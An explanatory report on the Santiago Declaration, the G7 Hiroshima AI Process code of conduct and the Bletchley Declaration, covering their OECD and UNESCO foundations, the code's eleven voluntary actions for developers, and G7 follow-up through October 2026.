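# The Hiroshima AI Process, the Bletchley Declaration and the Santiago Declaration

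## What are the three initiatives, and what did they build on?

The Santiago Declaration, the Hiroshima AI Process and the Bletchley Declaration are international initiatives on artificial intelligence (AI). Governments issued their main texts between 23 October and 2 November 2023. The texts state shared aims or expected conduct and are not legally binding. Different groups of countries wrote them to address different concerns. Two of the three initiatives build on earlier work by the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income democracies, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture.

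The Santiago Declaration came first. Ministers and other senior officials from Latin America and the Caribbean adopted it at a summit in Chile's capital on 23 and 24 October. It covers the ethics of AI in the region and draws mainly on a recommendation that UNESCO's member states had adopted two years earlier. UNESCO and CAF, the region's development bank, support the regional process. ECLAC's *Santiago Declaration* (2024) is a different text, in which the region's governments, meeting under that UN regional commission in November, adopted a digital agenda for the information society.

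On 30 October the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, published a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct with 11 voluntary actions (the Hiroshima code). Both came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which G7 leaders had set up at their summit in Japan that May. They are meant mainly for companies rather than the G7 governments, and cover organisations that develop "advanced AI systems". The G7 uses this term for the most advanced foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) and generative AI systems (those that produce text, images or other content).

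Two days later, the British government opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration there. It deals mostly with the risks of "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models, and some dangerous narrow ones, that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
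|---|---|
| 16 October | An OECD committee approves a new definition of "AI system" that plainly covers generative AI |
| 23–24 October | Ministers and senior officials adopt the Santiago Declaration |
| 30 October | The G7 publishes the Hiroshima guiding principles and code of conduct |
| 1–2 November | Governments meet at Bletchley Park and agree the Bletchley Declaration |
| 8 November | The OECD's governing council adopts the new definition |

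### Why 2023

Governments had been writing principles for AI since at least 2019. The technology available to ordinary people changed when the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and rival products followed within months. Gabriela Ramos, then the UNESCO official in charge of social and human sciences, wrote in her foreword to UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) that companies had put generative AI on the market before anyone had full assurance that it was safe or trustworthy. Millions of people quickly took it up, she wrote, although it could produce racist or biased results.

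Bias and accountability were old concerns that had become more urgent. A newer concern was how capable the models might become. In May 2023, the month the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima, several hundred researchers and executives, including the heads of leading AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Santiago summit focused more on the older concerns and Bletchley on the newer one, with the G7 somewhere between them.

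Scheduling probably also helps explain why all three came within the same fortnight. Japan held the G7 presidency only until the end of December, so the Hiroshima AI Process, which began in May, needed a result by the autumn.

### What "non-binding" means

Lawyers call texts of this kind soft law. They go by different names, and the differences matter a little. A note at the end of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sorts the roughly 460 legal instruments the OECD has developed since 1961 according to their legal force. Much the same distinctions apply outside the OECD.

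| Instrument | What it is | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A solemn statement by the governments at a meeting, usually of general principles or long-term goals | None | Santiago, Bletchley |
| Guiding principles | Short statements of how a certain group should behave | None | The G7's principles for AI developers |
| Code of conduct | More detailed actions, which members of the group may choose to follow | None by itself | The Hiroshima code |
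| Recommendation | A formal act of an international organisation, mainly for its member states | None, but members should try to carry it out | OECD 2019, UNESCO 2021 |
| Treaty | An agreement that states sign and then ratify | Binds the parties once it is in force | The Council of Europe's AI convention |

A declaration is a government's promise, which no court can enforce and no inspector checks. The OECD describes its recommendations as a political commitment, with an expectation that adhering countries "will do their best to implement them". A country that falls short may face awkward questions from its peers or in a report, but little else.

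Soft law can still become hard law when legislators copy it. The clearest example is the OECD's definition of an AI system. According to the OECD, the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use it in legislation, regulatory frameworks or guidance. They were not required to adopt it, but it was available when officials needed a definition, and a shared definition helps make different countries' rules compatible.

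The Council of Europe's convention on AI shows how slow a binding agreement can be. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation in Strasbourg, separate from the European Union, and the Council of Europe (2026) calls the convention the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. The first governments signed it on 5 September 2024, but signing alone does not make a state a party. By October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026, and no date of entry into force. By comparison, the G7 published a code about five months after launching its process.

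Even the treaty lets its parties choose how to cover private companies. They may apply its principles and obligations to companies directly, as Norway has declared it will, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine chose to do. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, the European Union has declared that it will meet this duty through its AI Act. Binding and non-binding texts therefore differ less in what they require of companies than their legal status suggests. The clearer difference is that a party to a treaty in force has legal obligations to the other parties.

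### The G7, the OECD and UNESCO

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union takes part in its meetings. It has no founding treaty or permanent staff. A different member chairs it each year and sets much of the agenda. This structure makes the G7 quick to act but poorly equipped to follow up, so it often turns to the OECD for that.

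The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), which has its secretariat in Paris, usually compiles statistics, compares policies and develops common standards. Its 38 member countries include all of the G7 and four from Latin America: Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico. China, India and Russia are not members.

UNESCO is close to universal, with 193 member states when it adopted its recommendation on AI in November 2021. The United States was not a member then. It rejoined in 2023, but in July 2025 announced that it would leave again. A State Department spokesperson called membership "not in the national interest of the United States" and accused UNESCO of promoting "divisive social and cultural causes" (Michigan Public, 2025). This is the third American withdrawal, according to Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* (2025), and it takes effect on 31 December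 2026. Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, said she deeply regretted the decision (UN News, *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency*, 2025).

The departure has no legal effect on the recommendation, which was never binding, but it matters more politically. From January 2027, the country that is home to several of the leading AI developers will be outside the organisation whose work the Santiago Declaration mainly draws on, while remaining in the G7 and the OECD.

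### The OECD AI Principles

The OECD's work on AI policy began with a forum in 2016. In May 2018 its committee on digital policy agreed to form an expert group, which grew to more than 50 people from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and the OECD's council, meeting at ministerial level, adopted the finished text on 22 May 2019. The OECD describes it as the first intergovernmental standard on AI.

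The first half contains five principles for everyone who plays an active part in the life of an AI system, from design to retirement. In their current wording they come to this:

- **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequalities and protecting natural environments.
- **The rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.** This principle covers non-discrimination and labour rights, human oversight, and misinformation that AI amplifies, with due regard for freedom of expression.
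- **Transparency and explainability.** People should know when they are dealing with an AI system. Those whom its output harms should get enough information to challenge it.
- **Robustness, security and safety.** Systems should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. If one threatens undue harm, people should be able to override it, repair it or shut it down safely.
- **Accountability.** Those who build and run systems should answer for them, keep data and decisions traceable, and manage risk at every phase.

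The second half is for governments, which should invest in research, including open datasets and work on social and ethical questions. They should foster the data, computing power and networks that AI depends on, and let developers test systems in controlled settings before wider use. Workers should get training and, where AI displaces them, social protection. The last recommendation is to cooperate across borders, particularly on technical standards and on indicators for comparing countries' progress.

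Much of this is qualified by phrases such as "as appropriate", "where feasible and useful" and "consistent with the state of the art". These qualifiers are sensible in a text meant to last, since nobody in 2019 could know what would be technically possible in 2024. But they also make it hard to show that any government or company has failed to comply.

The OECD has revised the text twice. On 8 November 2023 it changed only the definition of an AI system, which now describes "a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers" how to generate outputs from the input it receives. The OECD listed "content" among those outputs to make clear that the definition covers generative AI, and acknowledged that some systems keep changing after release. On 3 May 2024 it added provisions on misinformation, deliberate and accidental misuse, and the ability to override or decommission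 a system that misbehaves. It also added an explicit reference to environmental sustainability and moved the passages on traceability and risk management under accountability.

Forty-two countries initially adopted the OECD's AI principles: the OECD's 36 members at the time, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Colombia and Costa Rica have since become full OECD members, and the OECD now counts 47 adherents to the principles. Seven of the original 42 were Latin American, including Chile and Mexico, so several governments in the region had an AI standard to refer to well before the Santiago summit.

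The principles reached more countries through the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, India and Russia. At their Osaka summit in June 2019, the G20 leaders welcomed a set of "G20 AI Principles" drawn from the OECD text. Welcoming principles is a weaker act than adhering to a recommendation, but it brought the OECD's wording to governments outside its membership.

The committee follows up by reporting to the OECD's council. The first report, in 2024, was a favourable assessment by the OECD of its own Recommendation. It concluded that countries were carrying out the Recommendation and that the text remained a useful reference for national policy, though parts needed updating. The next report is due within five years of the revision, and after that the committee need only report every ten years, which is slow for this subject.

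### The Global Partnership on AI

When the OECD adopted its principles, Canada and France were already promoting a separate body, initially called the International Panel on AI. The OECD instructed its digital policy committee to take that initiative into account. The European Union and fourteen countries, including India, Mexico and Singapore, launched it in June 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI. The OECD wrote standards, whereas the partnership was meant to have experts work on applied projects, in groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. UNESCO joined as an observer at the end of 2020.

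The OECD hosted the partnership's secretariat from the beginning, many governments belonged to both, and the two bodies' experts worked on overlapping topics. In July 2024, at a meeting in New Delhi, the governments agreed to combine the partnership with the OECD's AI work. The combined body kept the partnership's name, and countries outside the OECD, such as India, take part on equal terms with OECD members.

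### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO's General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, asked in November 2019 for a global standard on AI ethics and adopted one on 23 November 2021. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is much longer than the OECD's text and more ambitious in scope, but no more binding. Member states are to apply it "on a voluntary basis", through laws or other measures that suit their constitutions.

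It is built in layers. At the top are four values: human rights and dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusiveness; and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles turn these into something more concrete:

1. proportionality and doing no harm
2. safety and security
3. fairness and non-discrimination
4. sustainability
5. privacy and data protection
6. human oversight and determination
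7. transparency and explainability
8. responsibility and accountability
9. awareness and literacy
10. governance that is adaptive and open to many stakeholders

The principles are followed by actions for governments in eleven policy areas: ethical impact assessment, governance, data, development and international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health.

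About half of UNESCO's principles resemble those on the OECD's list. But UNESCO's members also agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring (rating people on their general behaviour) or for mass surveillance, and that, as a rule, humans should not cede life-and-death decisions to it. The OECD text does not single out any uses in this way. UNESCO's text also covers inequality between countries at some length. According to its preamble, low- and middle-income countries have been underrepresented in the debate on AI ethics, and the most technologically advanced countries have "a responsibility of solidarity with the least advanced". Under the text, developers from countries with ethical standards should keep to those standards when they export to countries without them. This attention to inequality probably helps explain why governments in Latin America and the Caribbean chose the text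 as their starting point.

UNESCO declined to adopt a single definition of AI, reasoning that any definition would have to change with the technology. Its text describes systems that process information in a way that "resembles intelligent behaviour". That description has held up reasonably well, but it is less useful for drafting a statute than the OECD's definition.

The arrangements for checking progress are loose. UNESCO's constitution obliges members in general terms to report on what they have done about its recommendations, but this Recommendation sets no reporting cycle. Member states should monitor their own policies "credibly and transparently", and they may wish to consider an ethics commission, an observatory or a regulatory sandbox (a supervised setting for trying out new systems). UNESCO's role is to supply methods and collect experience. The Recommendation's main practical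 product has been two of those methods, which assess how prepared a country is and evaluate particular AI systems.

### How UNESCO assesses a country

UNESCO launched both tools in Prague in December 2022. Its *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) is a long questionnaire covering five dimensions: legal, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical. Some questions require a judgement, such as whether the national AI strategy has a budget, whether anyone has assessed if the strategy works, and whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in a public service. Others require a number, such as the share of people with access to electricity or the distance to the nearest data centre, and UNESCO can often fill these in beforehand from public datasets.

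An annex outlines the process in seven steps, which countries can adapt:

1. UNESCO picks a country after consulting its field offices, or after the country asks.
2. It secures political support at a high level and sets up a national team from ministries, universities, civil society and business.
3. A local consultant or research body coordinates the team and pulls its answers together.
4. A launch event brings in senior politicians and trains the team, which agrees a plan with milestones.
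5. A workshop at the halfway point deals with missing data, if necessary by going back to the politicians.
6. A closing workshop presents a draft report to a wider audience and introduces the ethical impact assessment.
7. UNESCO publishes the report, with a roadmap of the institutions the country should build or strengthen.

A country can request a new assessment later. UNESCO explicitly avoids ranking countries because it wants them to learn from each other. The drawback is that no government faces the embarrassment of a low ranking. The method also depends on the cooperation of the government whose laws and policies are under review. An independent consultant offers some protection against a flattering result, but according to the annex, access to the information requires political backing.

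Chile, the host of the Santiago summit, went through UNESCO's AI readiness assessment early. UNESCO worked with the Chilean government and a consultancy for a year to develop recommendations for updating the national AI policy and creating new governance institutions. Brazil, Senegal and Morocco were part of the same project, and UNESCO was working with more than fifty countries at that point. More recently, UNESCO and the Indian technology ministry launched India's report at the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, as described in CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

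### How UNESCO assesses a system

The ethical impact assessment works at a much smaller scale. UNESCO designed it mainly for officials who buy AI systems for government, because it sees procurement as one of the main ways algorithms enter sensitive public services. Companies can use it too. Officials should start it while they are still deciding what they need, use it again to choose a supplier and write the contract, and return to it regularly once the system is running.

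It begins with scoping questions. The team describes the system, its purpose, and whether users can opt out of its output or challenge it. The team then has to justify using AI, including whether anyone considered a simpler method or one without an algorithm. It also has to explain whether somebody could adapt the system for social scoring or mass surveillance, and what would prevent that. The team names who has the final say and plans how to consult the people the system will affect, starting with those who have the least power over its design.

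The second part goes through UNESCO's principles. For each one, the team first answers questions about procedure. For safety and security, these include whether anyone tested the system before use and how the team would know if someone had corrupted the training data. Next, the team lists and grades the good and bad effects it can foresee. It grades harms by scale (from "moderate/minor" to "catastrophic"), scope (who suffers the harm and for how long), how far the damage can be repaired, and likelihood. Finally, the team writes down what it will do about each harm, including the circumstances in which it would stop the system immediately.

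A purchasing office will often not know the answers. If it owns neither the data nor the design, it can complete the description, the proportionality test and part of the governance section, then send the rest to bidders as part of the tender. Their answers can count towards the choice of supplier. This may be the tool's most useful feature, since it gives companies that want the contract a reason to answer even though the text is voluntary.

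UNESCO concedes that severity is relative and depends partly on "the arbitrary judgement of project teams", so two offices could grade the same system differently. Outsiders could challenge the grades if governments published their completed assessments, which UNESCO encourages but does not require.

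## What does the Hiroshima AI Process ask of AI developers?

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Hiroshima code) is an eight-page list of 11 actions that companies and other organisations should take when they develop these systems. The actions range from testing models for dangerous capabilities to protecting personal data. All are voluntary, and most leave the developer to decide how much to do.

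### From the summit to the code

The G7 leaders set up the process in their communiqué of 20 May 2023. They told their ministers to form a working group on generative AI with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, and to hold discussions by the end of the year. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ quoted the topics they suggested: governance, intellectual property including copyright, transparency, foreign information manipulation including disinformation, and "responsible utilisation". The list did not include weapons or cyber attacks, which now come first among the risks in the code.

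The working group began by finding out what worried its members. The OECD sent them a questionnaire and wrote up the answers over the summer in *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which describes the results as a snapshot of the first half of 2023. Their shared concerns included transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety. They also hoped for higher productivity, better healthcare and help with the climate crisis.

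The G7's digital ministers met online on 7 September 2023, welcomed the OECD's report and published ten draft principles for AI developers. In their statement, they called a code of conduct for developers "one of the most urgent priorities for global society". By 30 October, the G7 had expanded the list to eleven principles and reworded most of the original ten.

| Subject | Draft of 7 September | Final text of 30 October |
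|---|---|---|
| Testing | Safety measures "prior to deployment" | Measures "throughout the development" and afterwards |
| After release | "Endeavor to identify" vulnerabilities | "Identify" them, and "where appropriate" also incidents and misuse |
| Sharing information | Responsible sharing | Responsible sharing and the reporting of incidents |
| Security | Cybersecurity and insider threats | The same, plus physical security |
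| Marking AI content | Watermarks or other techniques | The same, "where technically feasible" |
| Research | Societal, environmental and safety risks | Societal, safety and security risks, with the environment only in the details |
| Technical standards | Alignment with recognised standards | Adoption "where appropriate" |
| Data and intellectual property | No principle yet | A new eleventh principle |

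Some of these changes made the text stricter. For instance, developers should now look for risks throughout development, not only shortly before release. Other changes gave developers more freedom, particularly on watermarks and standards. The eleventh principle addressed copyright and data protection, which the ministers had written in September that they were still considering.

In the G7 leaders' statement of 30 October 2023, the heads of government welcomed the principles and the code, called on developers to commit to the code, and told their ministers to finish a wider framework by the end of the year. The ministers endorsed this Comprehensive Policy Framework on 1 December. The leaders acknowledged it on 6 December, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The framework has four elements:

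1. the OECD's report on generative AI
2. the guiding principles, in one version for developers and another for everyone involved with AI
3. the code of conduct
4. joint projects, such as a competition to find and test ways of countering disinformation, which the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and UNESCO supported

Only the joint projects and the second version of the principles were new in December. The ministers also agreed on a work plan for 2024. They would seek support from more governments, press developers to commit to the code, and work out with the OECD how to monitor what developers did.

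### Two sets of principles and a code

The three Hiroshima texts overlap a great deal. The guiding principles for developers are 11 short statements. The code repeats them and adds detail on how to carry them out, so a company needs the code to know what to do.

The principles for all AI actors extend the 11 statements to organisations that supply or use advanced AI systems, but only "when and as relevant and appropriate". For example, a bank that buys a chatbot cannot test the underlying model during its development, but it can watch for misuse and protect its customers' data. The G7's statement of 1 December 2023 adds a twelfth principle, under which all AI actors should improve their own digital literacy and, where appropriate, other people's, including on how AI can worsen the spread of disinformation. They should also share information about new risks.

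The ministers noted that the relevant principles also apply to people who use open-source advanced AI. This clarification is useful because someone who downloads and modifies a model may have no further contact with its developer.

### Testing before release

Under the first action, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks at every stage of a system's life. They should test systems in several ways, including red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm), using both their own staff and independent outsiders. They should run these tests in a secure environment and at several checkpoints, especially before release. They should also keep records of their datasets, processes and decisions so that somebody can trace how a problem arose.

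The G7 names seven kinds of risk to which developers should pay attention:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and in particular whether a system makes them easier to design, acquire or use, including for groups other than states
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in software
- dangers to health and safety, including what happens when systems interact, use tools, control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure
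- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harm to individuals, communities and society, such as discrimination or breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including help with disinformation
- chain reactions, in which one event goes on to affect an entire city, community or field of activity

The G7 notes that cyber capabilities can also help defenders, so a developer may have good reason to include them.

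This 2023 list has aged quite well. It covers tool use and self-replication, which were fairly remote concerns for most chatbot users at the time. Its main omission is the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, or that people can no longer control it. The fourth action mentions "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities", but only as something developers should share information about.

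Deciding what to do with the results is harder. Suppose a developer finds that a new model gives a beginner noticeable help with a dangerous virus. Under the code, the developer should apply "appropriate mitigation" so that the system does not pose "unreasonable risks". It could delay the release, train the model to refuse such requests or limit access to vetted laboratories. It could also conclude that the help is too slight to matter and release the model as planned. The code allows all of these responses because the G7 set no level of danger at which a developer should hold a model back.

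### Monitoring after release

Under the second action, developers should keep watching for vulnerabilities, incidents, new risks and misuse once a system is on the market, and deal with what they find. The G7 suggests paying or rewarding outsiders who report flaws responsibly. Developers should keep a record of reported incidents and make it easy for many kinds of people to report a vulnerability.

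For a company that runs its model on its own servers, this means having staff who look for patterns of abuse, a public channel for reports and a log of what has gone wrong. This is much harder for a company that publishes its model for anyone to download, because it cannot see how people use their copies. The G7's code has no separate provisions for such developers.

### Transparency reports and risk policies

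The third action is to publish a transparency report for every significant new release. It should cover:

- the tests that the developer carried out for risks to safety, security, society and human rights
- what the system can do, and the limits on its performance that affect where people should use it
- its effects on safety and society, such as bias or threats to privacy
- the results of the red-teaming that the developer used to decide whether the system was ready to leave development

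The reports should be clear enough for customers and users to interpret the system's output. Publishing them is one of the easier actions for outsiders to check, since anyone can see whether a report exists, but judging a report's quality is harder. The G7 asks for "meaningful information" about "significant releases", and the developer decides what both phrases mean. A developer could treat a large upgrade as a minor version and publish nothing.

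The fourth action asks developers to share information with each other, governments, researchers and civil society, including evaluation reports and details of security risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Developers should also set up or join bodies that work on common standards and methods. They may protect their intellectual property when they report. The G7 did not say which authority developers should tell about an incident, in what form or how soon, so two developers with the same kind of accident could reasonably report it to different authorities, months apart.

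Under the fifth action, developers should write, publish and regularly update policies on how they govern AI and manage risk, and train their staff to follow them. Their privacy policies should cover what users type and what the system produces, as well as personal data in general.

### Protecting the model

The sixth action deals with the security of buildings and computer systems, and with security risks from the developer's own employees. The most important thing to protect is usually the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training that determine how it behaves. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's controls, and can often remove its safeguards with a little further training.

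Developers should store and work with the weights in a secure environment that few people can access. They should assess their cybersecurity risks, have a process for handling vulnerabilities and review their defences regularly. They should also have a programme for detecting employees or contractors who might steal or leak the model. This programme should match the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets.

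That last comparison is one of the few standards in the code, but it depends on each company's own practices, so a company that guards its trade secrets poorly could meet it with poor security. But developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent theft, so most large companies would probably have taken this action anyway. The G7 wanted to prevent "unsanctioned" release of weights, which leaves developers free to publish them deliberately.

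### Marking AI-generated content

Under the seventh action, developers should help people recognise content that AI has produced. They can do this with a watermark, which is a signal in the content that software can detect, or with provenance data, which is a record of where a file came from. The G7 says this record should identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user. Developers should also try to offer tools that let people check whether content came from the developer's systems. Where possible, they should use labels or disclaimers so that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

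All this applies "where technically feasible", which is fair because watermarks are harder to build into a short text than into an image, and people can sometimes remove them by editing. A more practical weakness is that each developer's tool need only recognise that developer's content. A journalist with a suspicious video might have to try a dozen tools, and negative results from all of them would not prove that the video was real. Common standards would help, and the G7 asks for them in the tenth action.

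### Research, social benefit, standards and data

The other four actions are shorter:

- Under the eighth, developers should give priority to research on safety, security and social risks, and invest in ways to reduce them. The topics include protecting children, avoiding bias and limiting damage to the environment. The G7 encourages developers to share what they learn.
- The ninth concerns what developers build. They should give priority to systems that help with the climate crisis, global health, education and other large problems, and should support public education about AI.
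- The tenth is to help write international technical standards and, where appropriate, use them. These could cover testing methods, cybersecurity, public reporting and watermarks.
- The eleventh deals with the data that goes into a system. Developers should manage its quality so as to reduce harmful bias, stop their systems from divulging confidential information, and respect privacy and copyright.

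The ninth is hard to break, because almost any large developer can point to a health or education project. The eleventh has the softest wording, even though copyright was among the leaders' original topics. The G7 only encourages developers to adopt "appropriate safeguards" for protected content. It lists "transparency" as a possible measure, but no passage calls on developers to publish what they trained a model on, so the code gives authors little help in finding out whether a company used their books.

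### How firm is the wording?

The G7 usually uses "should" for developers in the code. It uses "must" only once, in a sentence about states' duties under human rights law. In eight places within the 11 actions, it only says that organisations "are encouraged" to do something, and it adds "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" to many of the rest. In a few sentences it says that organisations "commit" to something, which can only apply to those that have chosen to endorse the code.

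The G7 also set no numerical thresholds. It did not say how capable a model must be to count as one of "the most advanced", for example by setting a minimum amount of computing power used in training. Nor did it set deadlines or a minimum number of tests.

The strongest statement, which comes before the numbered actions, is that organisations should not build or release advanced AI systems in ways that weaken democratic values, do particular harm to people or communities, help terrorists or other criminals, or seriously endanger safety, security or human rights. The G7 called such conduct "not acceptable", but it named nobody to decide whether a developer has done this and provided no procedure for complaints. Developers therefore judge themselves unless a national law applies. UNESCO's members were more specific two years earlier, when they named social scoring and mass surveillance as uses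 to avoid.

The Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024) explains that the code's wording is somewhat abstract so that parties with different views can agree on it. The European Union was then negotiating a binding AI law, while the United States relied mainly on voluntary promises from companies, and both had to be able to accept the text. The code therefore lets jurisdictions carry out the actions in their own ways. The G7 also presented it as guidance for developers to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules.

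Yutaka Matsuo, a University of Tokyo professor who chaired the Japanese government's AI strategy council, defended the result in the same article. He thought it important to be as specific as possible, and considered the code's level of detail a great achievement for an international agreement. He also valued the speed, since the technology was moving so fast. The named risks and the passage on watermarks support his point about detail, because the ministers' draft neither listed specific dangers to test for nor explained what provenance data should include.

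The objection is that two developers can both say they follow the code while doing very different things. One might spend months on outside testing and the other a week on internal checks, and nothing in the text would show that the second had fallen short. The Japanese government's article describes the code as actions that developers "must abide by", which makes it sound firmer than it is. In late 2023, vague wording that everyone could accept quickly was probably better as a stopgap than a precise text that would have taken years. That argument is weaker now that the G7 has had three years to add detail.

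### Has the G7 revised the code?

The code does not appear to have been updated since 2023. G7 leaders promised in October 2023 to review and update it "as necessary", and ministers repeated the promise in December. In September 2025, the *Documents of Achievement* page on the process's official website still carried the 2023 wording, including the promise of a review.

The G7 and the OECD have instead revised the questionnaire through which organisations report on the code. The questionnaire is easier to change than the code because leaders do not need to reach a new agreement on what developers should do. A revised questionnaire can also make the answers more precise, but it cannot add an expectation missing from the code, such as a point at which a developer should stop.

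### The Friends Group and its partners

Japan has led the G7's effort to find support from outside its own membership. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 at an event alongside the OECD's annual ministerial meeting. Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off* put the initial membership at more than 49 countries and regions. Kenya, Nigeria, Brunei, Israel, Cambodia and Vietnam joined later that year, according to the ministry's *News & Updates* log.

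By March 2026 the group had 66 members. The latest list, from August 2026, has 69 countries and the European Union, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, a Japanese news site article based on communications ministry documents. That is ten times the G7's membership, and the list includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Mexico, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

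A government can join simply by declaring that it supports the "spirit" of the process. It does not have to pass a law or persuade any company to adopt the code. Kishida said that members would work with Japan to put the principles and the code into practice, but they can choose how.

Companies and other organisations can join a parallel Partners' Community, which supports the Friends Group's activities. It began with 16 members in February 2025, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2026). CAIDP, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, is an American non-profit and itself a partner. The ministry's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) shows that by October 2025 the other partners included Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, several large Japanese technology companies, the World Bank and SaferAI, a European non-profit that works on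 AI risk. There were 38 partners in March 2026 and 52 by October. A company can be a partner without publishing a report on how it follows the code, so the number of partners is weak evidence of compliance.

The Friends Group has met twice in person, both times in Tokyo. Attendance at the second meeting, on 15 and 16 March 2026, gives a better idea of how active the members are. According to the *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2026), 34 of the 66 members attended, including Japan, and nine of them sent a minister. Thirty-two partner organisations also came, and Brazil attended as an observer.

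The meeting produced an action plan for members to carry out voluntarily over the following year. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) lists the planned workshops, seminars, websites and training courses, and who will run them. Some of the work should be useful. Singapore and Japan planned to compare the Hiroshima code with South-East Asia's guide to AI governance, so companies can see where the two differ. SaferAI offered a workshop on how to model large-scale risks from frontier AI. Adobe proposed a seminar with the camera makers Sony, Nikon and Canon on provenance data, which relates directly to the code's seventh action. The World Bank and Japan were to run courses for governments with less expertise.

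Other entries mostly describe what a company already does. Anthropic's entry lists its transparency website, its economic research and its safety policy. In its entry, Google says it promotes structured documentation and applies AI to social problems. The plan contains no new commitment by a developer to test a model in a certain way or withhold one from release. It is best understood as a programme for spreading knowledge of the code, particularly among governments that had no part in writing it.

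### What the G7 has done since 2023

Italy, which chaired the G7 in 2024, concentrated on monitoring. The leaders welcomed work on a reporting framework for the code at their summit in Apulia that June, and the G7 completed the framework by the end of the year.

Canada took over the G7 presidency in 2025 and gave more attention to the economy. At the Kananaskis summit in June, the leaders issued a statement on AI for prosperity. CADE's *G7 Leaders issue joint statement on AI for prosperity* describes its main aims as economic growth, better public services and international cooperation, while dealing with AI's social, environmental and ethical problems. In December, the ministers met in Montréal and followed the leaders' statement with practical advice on how small and medium-sized businesses could adopt AI. The opening of the G7's ministerial declaration of 9 December 2025 refers to "economic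 competitiveness and prosperity". The G7 also continued to work on safety. Its group of financial cyber experts encouraged governments to monitor AI and deal with the new cybersecurity risks it might bring, in a statement published in October by HM Treasury (2025), the British finance ministry.

France, the chair for 2026, made AI safety one of four priorities for the digital ministers, who met in Paris on 29 May. The other three were the openness and adoption of AI, the resilience and resource use of digital technology, and the protection of young people online. The ministers praised the revised reporting framework and welcomed the Friends Group's growth and its action plan.

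Two weeks later, on 13 June, Anthropic announced that it was closing off its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company said the American government had demanded, on security grounds, that foreigners be denied access to them, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). The G7 leaders' summit in Évian began on 15 June. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give other countries access to advanced American models. They also asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

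The Hiroshima code was of little use in this dispute. It sets out what developers should do before and after they release a model, but not which countries may use it. The G7 also has no formal power to overrule a member's government on that question.

In September, Canada proposed a more ambitious measure, an international "technology stability board". Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, told reporters on the 22nd that he had spoken to his G7 counterparts about the board, which would evaluate AI models before their release, according to CP24's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney had compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the world's financial system and coordinates its regulators. The board could fill one of the largest gaps in the Hiroshima code, which lets developers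 choose their own tests and judge the results. Its effect would depend largely on whether it could delay a release or only give an opinion, which Solomon did not make clear in his brief remarks.

The digital ministers met online on 20 October 2026, and France issued a chair's statement on frontier AI. Such a statement usually carries less weight than a joint declaration because the chair publishes it in its own name. According to 春夏冬, who worked from the Japanese ministry's provisional translation, the statement distinguishes two sources of danger. One is the models themselves, through cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, the risk that the 2023 code left out. The other is deliberate misuse, for cyber attacks or for developing chemical, biological or radiological capabilities.

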